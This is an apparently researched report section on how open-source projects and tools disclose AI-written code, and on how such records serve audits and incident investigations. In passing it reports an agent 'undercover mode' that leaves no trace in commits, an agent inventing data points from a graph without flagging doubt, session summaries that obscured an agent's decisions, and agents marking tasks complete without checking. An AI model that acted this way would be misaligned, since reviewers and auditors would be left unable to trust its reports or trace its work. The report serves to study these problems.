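Cooley's *California's New AI Laws Focus on Training Data, Content Transparency* (2024) says that the California AI Transparency Act does not apply to systems that generate text or code. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that the Act's definition of a provider includes companies whose systems generate text, but that its duties cover only images, video and audio. Under either reading, the provider of a chatbot that produces both pictures and code has to put a disclosure in the pictures but can leave the code unmarked.

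More duties under the California law take effect in 2027 and 2028, and legislators were already discussing changes when the first duties began. According to the National Law Review, the later duties extend to companies that host or distribute AI-generated images, video and audio. They don't bring source code under the law.

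## Whether developers disclose AI use

Neither watermarks nor detectors can reliably show whether AI wrote a particular commit, so open-source projects depend on contributors or their tools to disclose it. About half of the projects that have rules on AI require disclosure. Researchers have found few disclosures, and whether developers disclose AI use seems to depend more on the tool they use than on the rules that apply.

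### The rules that projects set

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub for rules on AI contributions and found them in 245. They added 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281 sets of rules. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Disclosure rules vary more: 48.8% require disclosure, 4.6% state that contributors need not disclose, and the rest give no guidance. At most 137 of the 2,000 popular projects, or about 7%, have rules that require disclosure.

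The rules are new and still changing. In 2026, maintainers created 84 of the 92 files devoted entirely to AI rules, and they have already revised about half. Projects may also be growing more permissive. In the earlier, smaller study by Hora and Robbes, 78% of policies allowed AI and 22% discouraged it, though "discouraged" is a broader category than "forbidden".

Most of these rules would not produce the records needed to find one model's code. Where projects say what to disclose, they mostly ask for a description of how the contributor used AI or the name of the tool. Only nine projects ask for the model's version. Projects ask for disclosure in the pull-request description more than twice as often as in the commit message, so most of these disclosures stay out of the Git history.

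The Linux kernel, Zig, PicoClaw and ClickHouse have four quite different rules.

When the Linux kernel project shortened its AI tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`, Brauner argued that the short form would still show reviewers which patches needed special care. In October the developers dropped the tag requirement, as Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called a ban on AI "utterly stupid", according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). The kernel documentation still requires the person who submits a patch to review all the AI-generated code, make sure its licence is compatible, and take full responsibility for it.

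The Zig programming language has a "Strict No LLM / No AI Policy" that covers prose as well as code. A contributor who used AI anyway has no reason to disclose it, since that would mean admitting a violation. The project's history will therefore contain almost no AI labels, whether or not people obey the policy.

PicoClaw, an AI assistant that its developers built largely with AI, requires one of three labels on every pull request. "Fully AI-generated" means that AI wrote the code and the contributor checked it. "Mostly AI-generated" means that the contributor made significant changes to an AI draft. "Mostly human-written" means that the contributor led and AI made suggestions or did nothing. Lena, who edited and added to the agent's code in `export.py`, would probably choose the middle label. Kornia, a computer-vision library, uses the levels human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated,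 and her file would count as AI-generated there because an agent produced most of it. Kornia's maintainers acknowledge that the line between AI-assisted and AI-generated is fuzzy and promise not to punish anyone for misjudging it. PicoClaw's lowest label has a different weakness, because it doesn't distinguish contributors who took some AI suggestions from those who used no AI.

The ClickHouse database project does not ask contributors to disclose AI use. Its rules compare AI to a code editor, an operating system or a keyboard. The Goose project, which develops a coding agent, tells contributors that it would be odd if they had not used a coding agent. The keyboard comparison works for review, where a maintainer can judge the code on its merits, but it works less well once the code is in use and somebody needs to find one model's recurring mistakes.

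Some projects go further and forbid the label. The maintainers of Requests, a widely used Python library, accept AI-assisted code but insist that contributors remove any AI co-author line and take ownership of every line of the code. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found rules both requiring and prohibiting disclosure in the instruction files that projects write for agents, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. Of 22,854 popular repositories, 26.3% had such a file. Among the files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting the AI and 3.5% required it. For pull-request descriptions, 5.7% required disclosure and 1.9% prohibited it. These shares are approximate because a language model did the sorting, and its topics often differed from a human reader's.

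A project's maintainers may reasonably need to know about AI use while they review a change and still object to a product's name in the permanent history. But Zarzycki found that rules requiring disclosure and rules against crediting the AI mostly came from different projects. An agent that follows an instruction to leave out the credit does so without its user making any decision, so a missing credit is no sign that the developer wanted to hide anything.

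### The certificate that contributors sign

The kernel and many other projects ask contributors to end each commit message with a `Signed-off-by` line. The line refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text that the kernel developers introduced in 2004, after the software company SCO had claimed in court that Linux contained code it owned. By signing off, a contributor certifies one of three things:

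- they wrote the contribution, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence;
- it builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable licence;
- somebody who certified the same thing passed it to them, and they have not changed it.

They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution indefinitely.

The Linux kernel project bars AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. A model holds no rights in code, so it cannot certify that it has the right to submit any. If the certification were false, nobody could hold the model responsible.

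A person who signs for a model's code is in a better legal position but may know little more about where the code came from. When Levin signed off a patch that a model had written for him, the certificate's phrase "in whole or in part" fitted badly because he had written none of the code. The second option is easier to sign honestly because it requires only the best of the signer's knowledge, and hardly anyone can know which training examples influenced a model's output. The certificate is therefore much better for identifying who is responsible for the code than for recording its origin.

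Git does not enforce the ban on agents signing off on commits. When someone commits with the `-s` option, Git automatically adds a `Signed-off-by` line with the name from the computer's settings. An agent running on a developer's computer could therefore sign off in her name, and the line would be identical to her own.

### How often commits credit AI

The most frequently quoted figure comes from *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025), which analysed 14,300 commits made between January 2023 and December 2025. A program sorted the commits by their wording and classified 29.5% as explicitly crediting AI, with phrases such as "generated by Claude". It classified 64.8% as only mentioning an AI tool, as in "Adding Copilot support", and 1.0% as acknowledging help without crediting the AI with writing anything. Rates of explicit credit differed greatly between tools.

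| Tool named in the commit | Commits | Explicit credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3,740 | 80.5% |
| ChatGPT | 1,480 | 12.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,834 | 9.0% |
| Cursor | 1,687 | 8.6% |
| CodeWhisperer | 557 | 1.4% |
| Tabnine | 691 | 1.3% |

The 29.5% is not the share of AI-assisted commits that disclose AI, because Kraishan found the commits by searching GitHub for the names of AI tools and phrases such as "ai generated". The search missed commits by developers who used an agent and did not mention it. It also returned many commits that involved no AI help, because people who build a plug-in for Copilot write "Copilot" in their commit messages.

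Suppose a company's developers make 1,000 commits with AI help and credit the AI in 30 of them. Another 70 commits mention Copilot because one team is building a plug-in for it. A search for AI terms would return 100 commits, and 30% of those would explicitly credit the AI, but the true disclosure rate is 3%.

The search also explains the paper's claim that 95.2% of commits show "widespread AI usage". Those commits mention AI, and Kraishan collected the whole set by searching for mentions of AI. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of how many developers use AI.

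The search terms for the sample also included the bare word "cursor", which matches commits about database and text cursors. This may partly explain why so few "Cursor" commits credit the editor. Kraishan describes a filter that kept only repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, but in the paper's own table, 92.8% of the commits come from repositories with fewer. The results probably describe small personal projects better than established ones.

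Kraishan also reports that the rate of explicit credit rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to about 40% in late 2025, and interprets this as a norm taking shape. But the rate rose from 6.0% in July 2025 to 58.9% in September, which is very fast for a norm to form. Commits that named Claude had a high and fairly steady rate throughout, so much of the rise could come from a growing share of Claude commits in the sample, without anybody changing their habits.

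Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, avoided the search problem by choosing the projects first. They looked for disclosures of AI use in all commits and pull requests from January to September 2026 in 11 quantum-computing projects and eight mainstream scientific projects in Python. In the median quantum project, 0.43% of pull requests disclosed AI use, compared with 4.56% in the median mainstream project. The corresponding rates for commits were 0.57% and 1.54%, but these count only attribution lines and omit commits that mentioned AI in an ordinary sentence.

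Li and colleagues treat these rates as a lower bound on AI use. They did not measure how many pull requests AI had helped to write, so nobody can calculate from their data what share of AI-assisted pull requests disclosed it. That share would be low on almost any assumption. If AI had helped with only one in ten pull requests at the median quantum project, about 4% of those would carry a disclosure. In a separate survey of people who work with quantum software, 715 of 917 said they used AI for quantum tasks, but those tasks included reading papers.

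A single person can account for most of a project's disclosures. In one of the 19 projects, half of the commits from 2026 disclosed AI use, but one maintainer had written 1,107 of the project's 1,145 disclosing commits. The project's overall rate doesn't show whether the other contributors used no AI or used it without disclosing it.

### Why contributors leave it out

No study has separated the reasons for silence and measured each one. The strongest evidence concerns the default settings of the tools.

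In Kraishan's data, the odds of explicit credit were 27 times as high for commits that named Claude as for commits that named Copilot. Kraishan suggests that communities around each tool have developed different cultures. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code adds its own credit line unless somebody removes it. Microsoft added a setting for crediting Copilot to its code editor, VS Code, only in March 2026, after Kraishan's study ended. Consistent with this explanation, 88% of the projects in Zarzycki's census that had agent files and an AI marker in their latest 100 commits had a marker from Claude.

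VS Code's setting for crediting Copilot as a commit co-author was off at first. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, a Microsoft product manager changed the default in April, and developers then found Copilot credited on commits they had written without it, even with Copilot disabled. heise online's *WTF* reports that the new default was meant to cover any Copilot feature used for a change, including single-line completions. In Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs*, one user said the co-author line could make a developer appear to have used an AI tool their employer had not approved. Microsoft switched the setting off again in May, and a developer involved said the reason was a bug, not the complaints.

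False credits to Copilot damaged the record more than missing ones did. Anyone searching for Copilot's code would find commits that people had written themselves, and those people could not easily prove it. The false credits also gave cautious developers a reason to turn off all automatic credit.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, credits itself by default, but the company has a version that does not. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that an update in March 2026 accidentally exposed the tool's source code. The code contained an "undercover mode", which DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* describes as a way to commit to public repositories without leaving a sign of the agent. A programmer's blog post, *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, adds that the mode exists only in Anthropic's internal builds and probably protects the codenames of unreleased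 models. That is a fair reason to leave out a model's name, but not to remove every mention of AI, since a line such as `Assisted-by: LLM` would have revealed no codename.

Disclosure may also bring extra work. Kraishan compared 311 pull requests that credited an AI explicitly with 2,897 that only mentioned one. Questions made up 38.4% of the comments on the first group and 31.2% on the second, which the paper reports as 23% more questions. The first group also drew about 21% more comments, but not significantly more formal reviews, and the tone of the comments was close to neutral in both groups. These differences are small, and the comparison is a poor test of the effect of disclosure. A pull request that mentions Copilot because it adds support for it is a different kind of change from one that Copilot wrote, so reviewers may have had different things to ask about.

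Experiments avoid that problem by showing reviewers the same code with different labels. In one at a large Chinese technology company, 1,026 engineers judged a piece of Python that another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. According to Dataconomy's *fear of judgment deters women from ai tools* (2025), ratings of the author's competence fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale when the label mentioned AI. The fall was larger, 0.83 points, when the author was a woman. A rule requiring everyone to disclose AI use would therefore put women at greater risk than men of being judged less competent.

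Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, tested whether the penalty appears among people who use AI all the time. At Microsoft, 447 engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly labeled each piece as written by a junior or senior engineer, with or without AI. The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author, and the study was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the one at the Chinese company. However, reviewers gave identical code lower marks for quality, readability and security when they thought a junior engineer had written it.

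The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Butler and colleagues point out that in the Chinese study the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves, who were a majority there. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code. The stigma may well fade as more reviewers use the tools, but the Microsoft researchers did not check whether participants had noticed the label, and only 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI. Their label also described a colleague who had used a tool, so the result may not apply to a volunteer maintainer who receives an agent's patch from a stranger.

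Disclosing AI use to a volunteer maintainer can have much more definite consequences than a lower rating. The rules of mypy, a tool that checks Python code, allow maintainers to close pull requests from newcomers if an AI wrote most of the code with little human input. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI submissions, including 91 threats to close pull requests and 39 threats to ban or block users. Most of the measures target careless work rather than AI use itself, but a newcomer may not trust a busy maintainer to tell the difference.

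Some contributors forget to disclose AI use, and others, like some of the kernel contributors Linuxiac wrote about, do not know the rule exists. Vague thresholds make disclosure even less likely, because a developer who accepts dozens of short completions a day cannot easily tell when their use becomes "significant". The game engine Godot has a more precise rule than most, presuming that a change of under 15 lines is trivial. But under that presumption, a contributor who sends ten AI-written changes of 14 lines each would have nothing to disclose.

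Fear of losing copyright gives projects more reason than individuals to avoid disclosing AI use, since a label can show competitors which code they may be free to copy. LPAR makes the opposite argument about the kernel's decision, saying that if nobody can tell which parts are AI-written, nobody can claim copyright in the rest, and companies could then ignore the GPL. This goes too far, because a copyright disclaimer need not identify the AI-written lines, and people wrote most of the kernel long before coding agents existed. In a lawsuit over one recently written module, however, the kernel's developers might have to prove who wrote it, and the history would no longer help them. Nobody appears to have surveyed developers about how often fear of losing copyright keeps them from disclosing AI use.

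### Mandates, automatic capture and norms

A disclosure mandate is the easiest remedy for a project to adopt, but mandates alone have had little effect. All eight mainstream projects that Li and colleagues studied ask about AI in their pull request forms, yet the median disclosure rate was under 5%. Only three of the 11 quantum projects ask, which may explain part of the gap in disclosure rates between the groups, although rates varied more within each group than between them. Compliance with the kernel's written rule was also uneven before its developers dropped it.

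Disclosure rules are hard to enforce because AI detectors make too many mistakes to prove that a particular contributor used AI. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, promises not to penalize contributors for using AI, but its maintainers will reject a pull request if they suspect undisclosed use. The promise is probably more useful than the threat, because maintainers can also suspect innocent people. If a project requires disclosure but rejects work disclosed as AI-written, the rule mainly punishes honest contributors and teaches newcomers to hide their AI use.

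Even a disclosure mandate that everybody ignores gives maintainers a clear reason to exclude somebody who is later found to have hidden AI use, and it tells careful contributors what the project expects. Whether disclosures help reviewers is a separate question. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey on the review of AI-written pull requests, lists provenance traces among the kinds of evidence whose effect on review still needs testing.

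The gap between Claude and Copilot suggests that automatic capture is better than mandates at producing records, but partial capture can mislead. Suppose two tools each write 500 commits in a project and each introduces 20 faults. If one tool's commits are labelled 80.5% of the time and the other's 9.0%, a search for faults in labelled commits finds about 16 from the first tool and two from the second. The first tool would look eight times as fault-prone. A vendor that expects this comparison has a commercial reason to leave its own label off unless its competitors label their code too.

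A company can solve much of this by choosing its developers' tools and settings. An open-source project can't control its contributors' computers, but it can ask for disclosure in the file that their AI agents read. Zarzycki found 59 repositories that use this file to require an AI credit in commit messages. The shap project, a Python library for explaining models' predictions, gives Claude a skill file (instructions for one task) that makes it track whether it wrote the solution independently, wrote it under the user's direction, or gave advice that the user carried out. Such instructions require no effort from contributors and record AI use that they would have forgotten to disclose. They fail if the contributor deletes the disclosure or pastes in code from a chatbot that never read the file. Zarzycki leaves open whether commits in the 59 repositories follow the instructions, which researchers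 could check from the public history.

Disclosure by contributors whom neither tools nor rules can reach depends on norms, and current norms conflict. Microsoft's engineers rated their comfort with disclosing AI-written code at 6.17 out of 7, an encouraging sign about stigma, though they were somewhat less keen for others to know. But familiarity with AI also makes disclosure seem pointless, as at ClickHouse, where AI is seen as just another tool. By the time developers find it easy to say "I used AI", the statement may therefore no longer be very informative. Details such as the model version and which parts it wrote would stay useful for longer, but few developers will volunteer them by hand on every commit.

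## Using the records in audits

In an audit, someone who did not write the software checks whether the software and its development process meet a set of rules. Internal reviewers, usually in a company's security or quality team, look for changes that need closer review. Customers check whether the supplier followed the process it promised in the contract. Certifiers compare the supplier's process with a published standard, and regulators can keep a product off the market.

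Regulated industries require the most detailed records. Makers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, which requires them to trace each requirement through the code to a test. For the most critical software, somebody other than the author has to do much of the checking. Medical-device makers keep a similar trace under IEC 62304, along with records of how they control each risk. Auditors of listed US companies sample changes to the systems behind the accounts and check that somebody authorised, tested and approved each one. Nuclear suppliers follow NQA-1, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. These rules predate coding agents and do not require a record of whether AI wrote the code. Several of them still depend on knowing who wrote it, because an auditor cannot otherwise tell whether somebody else checked the work.

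### Five audit questions

An auditor could ask five questions about the order limiter that Ada built with an agent in Kainan and Hershman's sample record.

| Audit question | Record that answers it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the limiter? | Git note or signed process evidence | Whether AI also wrote changes that carry no record |
| Did somebody other than Ada approve it? | The hosting platform's log of approvals | Whether that person read the code |
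| Did a check run after the last edit, and did it pass? | Test results for the commit, or the session log | Whether the check could have caught the fault |
| What did Ada ask for, and did the agent open the company's guidelines? | The linked task and the session log | Whether the agent followed the guidelines |
| Has anybody altered or left out records? | Signatures for alterations, an independent ledger for omissions | Events that the ledger could not observe |

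A company that routinely reviews and tests its code can already answer an auditor's questions about approval and testing, because its hosting platform stores approvals and test results whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Provenance records add which model was used and what instructions the agent received.

A valid record can still describe a process that breaks the rules. In the sample, Ada is both the owner and the reviewer. A gate that only requires a name in the reviewer field would let her change through, but an auditor applying a rule on independent review would reject it. For the gate to catch this, the company would have to add a rule that compares the two names. Other checks are harder to automate. Kainan and Hershman point out that software can check whether a model is on an approved list, but comparing fields cannot settle whether a change matched a requirement written in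 prose.

An auditor also has to find the right session logs. Khan and K S studied logs from 45 Copilot sessions and found 24 pairs in which the later session read a file that the earlier one had written. The median gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. Linking two sessions when one started within ten minutes of the other's end identified only six of the 24 pairs. An auditor therefore can't reliably work out from timestamps which sessions contributed to a commit, so the record has to list them.

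### Fitting agents to a nuclear quality standard

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, tried agent-assisted development under NQA-1 in spring 2026. The standard has about 150 software requirements and applies them in grades, with the strictest controls on software that affects safety. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes the work on TMAP8, an open-source program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, moves through materials. Fusion software does not have to meet NQA-1, but TMAP8's developers built it to comply.

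The team put its rules for agents in the repository's `AGENTS.md` file. Every commit had to state how much AI had contributed and in what way, link to a task that explained the purpose and design of the change, and come with a log of the session. Automatic tests had to pass, and an independent person had to review the result. An AI review could not replace this one. Bhave and colleagues then matched nine such practices to clauses of NQA-1 and sections of the laboratory's software quality plan, and concluded that the existing requirements were largely compatible with agents.

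The researchers tested the rules on two validation cases, which compare the program's output with published measurements. In the first, Claude Code turned a published model of tritium release from an irradiated ceramic into TMAP8 files. The agent left out a term for the tritium that escapes as heat repairs radiation damage in the material, copying an ambiguity in the original paper. The simulation then overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. The automatic checks alone had not caught the error, and people found it through critical review and extensive testing. The session log would probably not have revealed it, because it would show the agent reading the paper and implementing it faithfully, so the reviewers needed to know enough physics to question the paper itself.

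The second case, which the team merged in May, had no published model to copy. The developer and OpenAI's Codex tried several models of how deuterium, a form of hydrogen, leaves tungsten with a thin oxide layer, and produced about 70 commits. When the developer asked the agent to read data points off a graph, it missed some and made up others without expressing any doubt, and someone had to read the graph again by hand.

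Bhave and colleagues treat the person directing the work as its author, regardless of how much of the code the agent produced. NQA-1 requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. If the agent counted as the originator, the developer who prompted it could act as the independent verifier, and nobody else would need to look at the code. Treating the developer as the author means a second person must verify the code. It also keeps the developer responsible for the contents of the change, as the laboratory's plan requires. Authorship in this sense is separate from copyright, so a developer may be responsible for every line but own the copyright in only a few.

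The weak point was the log meant for people to read, because AI-generated summaries of the sessions "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways". An auditor who relied on them could miss where an agent chose one method over another. The paper suggests adding instructions to `AGENTS.md` to preserve key prompts and decisions, but the agents sometimes overlooked instructions in that file, especially in long sessions. For anything mandatory, such as including the raw log, the paper recommends a Git hook, which runs outside the agent's control. A hook can confirm that the log is there but not that a summary of it is accurate.

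The raw logs therefore have to remain available, but they take up space in the repository. Bhave and colleagues suggest keeping recent logs in full and storing simplified or compressed versions of older ones. Compression loses no information, but simplification could bring back the problem with the summaries, because an audit may well take place years after the work, when the logs could already have been simplified.

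The researchers also considered whether to put the AI model itself under NQA-1's controls for software tools, which include fixed versions and formal approval of changes. They saw little value in this because the same model can give different output for the same input. They would still record the model's version in case somebody needs it for a later analysis.

The case shows that a team can write agent rules that fit a strict standard. It is weaker evidence that an outside auditor would accept the result, since the same team wrote the rules, followed them and judged the fit. Validation cases are also unusually easy to check because an experiment supplies the right answer. An auditor has no such measurement for a billing system.

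### Work that agents finish without checking

Khan and K S used the same 45 sessions to measure how often an agent stopped without checking its work. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes. A program searched each of these for any check after the last edit, such as compiling the code, running the changed script, or opening the page in a browser. It found none in 224 of the 893 episodes, or 25.1%.

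The program made mistakes, so Khan read a random sample of 30 episodes from each group. Of the 30 that the program had called unverified, 25 really were. Of the 30 it had called verified, one was not. Correcting for both kinds of error gives the published estimate:

```
unverified share = 25.1% × 25/30 + 74.9% × 1/30 = 23.4%
```

The 95% confidence interval runs from 17.1% to 35.7%. The agent's to-do lists were less reliable. Of 322 items that it marked complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark. Khan and K S did not correct that figure for the program's errors.

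Khan, the only developer in the sample, also judged the episodes. The result depends heavily on what counts as a check. An early version of the program put the unverified share at 42.1% because it missed some of the ways the agent had tested its work, such as loading the changed module to see whether it failed. The final version still counts failed checks, which makes the unverified share look smaller. It also misses tests the developer ran outside the agent, which makes the share look larger.

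Code left unverified at the end of one episode may still be checked before release, either by the agent in the next episode or by the project's automatic tests before the merge. An auditor should therefore look for a passing check tied to the final commit and give little weight to an agent's statement that it has finished. Formal tests made up 4.5% of the checks in these sessions, so auditors who accept only formal test reports would miss most of the checking.

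### Whether a label makes reviewers more careful

Knowing that AI wrote a piece of code might prompt a reviewer to read it more closely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2024 laboratory study of 28 developers who could not reliably recognise machine-generated code. When told that the code was generated, they searched and verified more and repaired it better.

The larger Microsoft experiment on disclosure found no such effect. Butler and colleagues also counted the engineers' comments, and the AI label did not change the number. Three of the four pieces of code contained between two and four planted bugs, but a count of comments does not show whether the engineers found them. Microsoft's engineers read only that a colleague had used AI, whereas the laboratory participants learned that a machine had generated the code.

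*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change. A plain AI label probably helps most in projects where AI-written code is still unusual, and such code is no longer unusual at the largest software producers.

### Defects and rework in labelled AI code

Auditors would have a reason to look at labelled AI code first if it failed more often than human code, but the studies published so far disagree on whether it does. Two of them counted reverts, commits that undo an earlier change. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents and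 compared agents' commits with human ones in the same projects.

| Agent | Study | Agent changes reverted | Human changes reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Kraishan | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code | Kraishan | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | Kraishan | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | Kraishan | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Devin | Kraishan | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Aider | Khosravani and Mockus | 0.17% | 0.90% |
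| Claude Code | Khosravani and Mockus | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenHands | Khosravani and Mockus | 1.38% | 1.03% |

In Kraishan's data, only Codex and Devin have revert rates that differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain, and they differ in opposite directions. The human rate is roughly ten times as high as in the other study, partly because the methods differ. Kraishan looked for revert messages on the file that each pull request had changed most, so a revert of somebody else's change to that file would presumably count too. The Codex comparison is also looser than it appears, because only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the repositories that supplied the human ones. At least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex requests therefore came from projects with no human baseline.

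Kraishan also searched the added code for risky patterns, such as passwords written into it. The patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and a longer change has more chances to contain such a pattern.

Studies of later rework are just as sensitive to method. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed the lines added between May 2025 and May 2026 to 182 repositories chosen because they used agents regularly. They identified an agent's commits by its name in the author field or trailer. Developers changed AI-written lines about as often as human ones overall, but the rate of corrective changes was 46% higher for the AI lines. The AI commits also introduced more security weaknesses and more dependencies with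 known vulnerabilities.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed one set of 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Code from agents working under a developer's direction, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as a separate case, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis showed people changing Devin's code sooner than human code. But a single commit can rewrite hundreds of lines, and when the researchers allowed for this by grouping lines from the same repository, only three versions did. They also repeated Xia and Miller's design on their own data and likewise found no overall difference, but whether AI code needed more corrections depended on how they sorted commits into bug fixes and other changes.

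All these comparisons rely on labels, so they count unlabelled AI code as human. If AI wrote 600 of 1,000 commits and only 300 of those are labelled, the supposedly human group contains 300 AI commits and 400 human ones. If 12% of AI commits, labelled or not, and 8% of human ones contain a fault, the true gap is four percentage points. But 68 of the 700 commits (9.7%) in the supposedly human group are faulty, so the measured gap is only 2.3 points.

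*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a human comparison for this reason. The researchers ran automatic analysis tools on the code before and after 302,600 labelled AI commits and found that 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Nearly nine in ten issues were maintenance problems, such as unused variables. The commits fixed slightly more of those than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Of the issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. An auditor can use these figures to decide what to look for in AI-written code, but not to judge whether human code is any better.

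Labels also identify some tools and kinds of work more often than others. Codex opened 814,522 pull requests in a dataset that Khosravani and Mockus used, but they could identify only 843 of its commits, because projects usually squash its pull requests and lose the attribution. An auditor who searched the commit history for Codex would find almost nothing. Devin could be identified in both pull requests and commits. Among those that the researchers could classify, new features made up 45% of its pull requests and 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits. A study of pull requests and a study of commits can therefore produce different results for the same agent because they examine different work.

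Khosravani and Mockus also checked which commit had last touched a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. The result is encouraging, but it leaves out bugs that agents fixed.

Detectors avoid the labelling problem but add their own errors. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that probable AI code resembled matched human code in structure, that security differences depended on the programming language, and that commits involving AI needed more changes later. *AI Code in the Wild* found that some types of security weakness were more common in code its detector had marked as AI-written.

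On this evidence, auditors have no good reason to assume that AI-written code in general is worse than human code. Much of the data comes from 2025, and today's agents are considerably more capable, so the product rankings are probably out of date.

### Reviewing by authorship or by risk

The main argument against sorting code by authorship is that reviewers should spend their time where a mistake would do the most harm. A fault in a payment system harms customers equally whoever wrote it. NQA-1 already grades software by its role in safety. Authorship is also a poor filter once AI writes most of the code, and it may even send reviewers to the least dangerous parts first. *AI Code in the Wild* found that AI code in 1,000 leading repositories between 2022 and 2025 was concentrated in tests, documentation and boilerplate, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security settings.

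Defenders of authorship records reply that origin shows where errors cluster and whether anybody understood the code. The argument about clusters is convincing for particular models. *AI Code in the Wild* found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects, which suggests that a shared model had spread them. In Kraishan's data, passwords or keys written into the code appeared in 0.5% of pull requests from Codex and 3.3% of those from Claude Code. An auditor can use such differences only if the record names the model, preferably with its version.

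Code that developers don't understand is a real danger, but authorship is only indirect evidence of understanding. People have normally thought about how a function works if they wrote it, and may not have if they accepted it from an agent. But a developer can also study an agent's code closely, or paste in a function from a website without reading it. Records of review are more direct evidence. Xia and Miller found that for each increase of ten percentage points in the share of changes a project merged without review, its AI-written code received about 6% more maintenance. Projects that skip review may be careless in other ways, so this does not prove that review made the difference. *AI Code in the Wild* also found that faults introduced by AI lasted longer when review was shallow.

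An auditor can combine the two approaches by selecting changes by risk, then using provenance to decide which to read first. Suppose a release contains 1,000 changes, AI wrote 800 of them, and the auditor has time to read 50, so the AI label alone leaves too many. Sixty of the 1,000 touch payments or customer data. In 12 of those, an agent wrote the code, nobody but the person who prompted it approved the change, and no check ran after the last edit. The auditor reads those 12 first and spends the remaining time on the other 48 risky changes, including any with no AI label.

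## Using the records to investigate incidents

An incident investigator starts from a failure and works back to its cause using whatever records survive, whereas an auditor samples changes before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the shop releases Lena's `export.py`, and a month later its accountant finds that November's sales are too high because the spreadsheet includes refunded orders. Line 23, which Claude wrote, determines which orders are included.

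### Tracing one fault

The investigator first has to find the change that caused the fault. Investigators usually start with program logs, but *Inquest* (2026) explains that these show where a failure surfaced, not where it began. Its benchmark pairs 38,001 real incidents with the code that fixed them, and 49% of the reports name none of the files that the fix touched. Logs may be even less helpful for AI-written code. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined 4,550 pull requests and found that agents changed logging code less often than people did in 58.4% of the projects. The export left no error message because nothing crashed.

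A provenance record adds almost nothing to the search for the commit that introduced a fault, because Git's own history is enough. Given one good version and one bad one, the `git bisect` command has the developer test the commit halfway between them, then repeats this on the half that contains the fault. With 1,000 commits in between, the search takes about ten tests.

A provenance record helps more in establishing who or what wrote the line. Git blame shows Lena's name on line 23, while a Git AI note would attribute the line to a particular session and model. The note helps only if blame has found the right commit, and *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that the standard method of tracing bugs through blame goes wrong when a commit only reformats code or mixes several changes. Session logs can also mislead. Khan and K S found that 40 of the 3,548 file changes their agent requested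 never succeeded, so an investigator who read only the requests would credit the agent with edits that never reached the file.

A session log helps most with recovering the instructions. The commit message and the linked task might contain only "Add order export". The log could show that Lena asked for one row per order, and that Claude opened `sales_report.py` and copied its filter, which a colleague had written in 2021, before the shop gave refunds. The fault therefore predates the agent's work and is still in the sales report.

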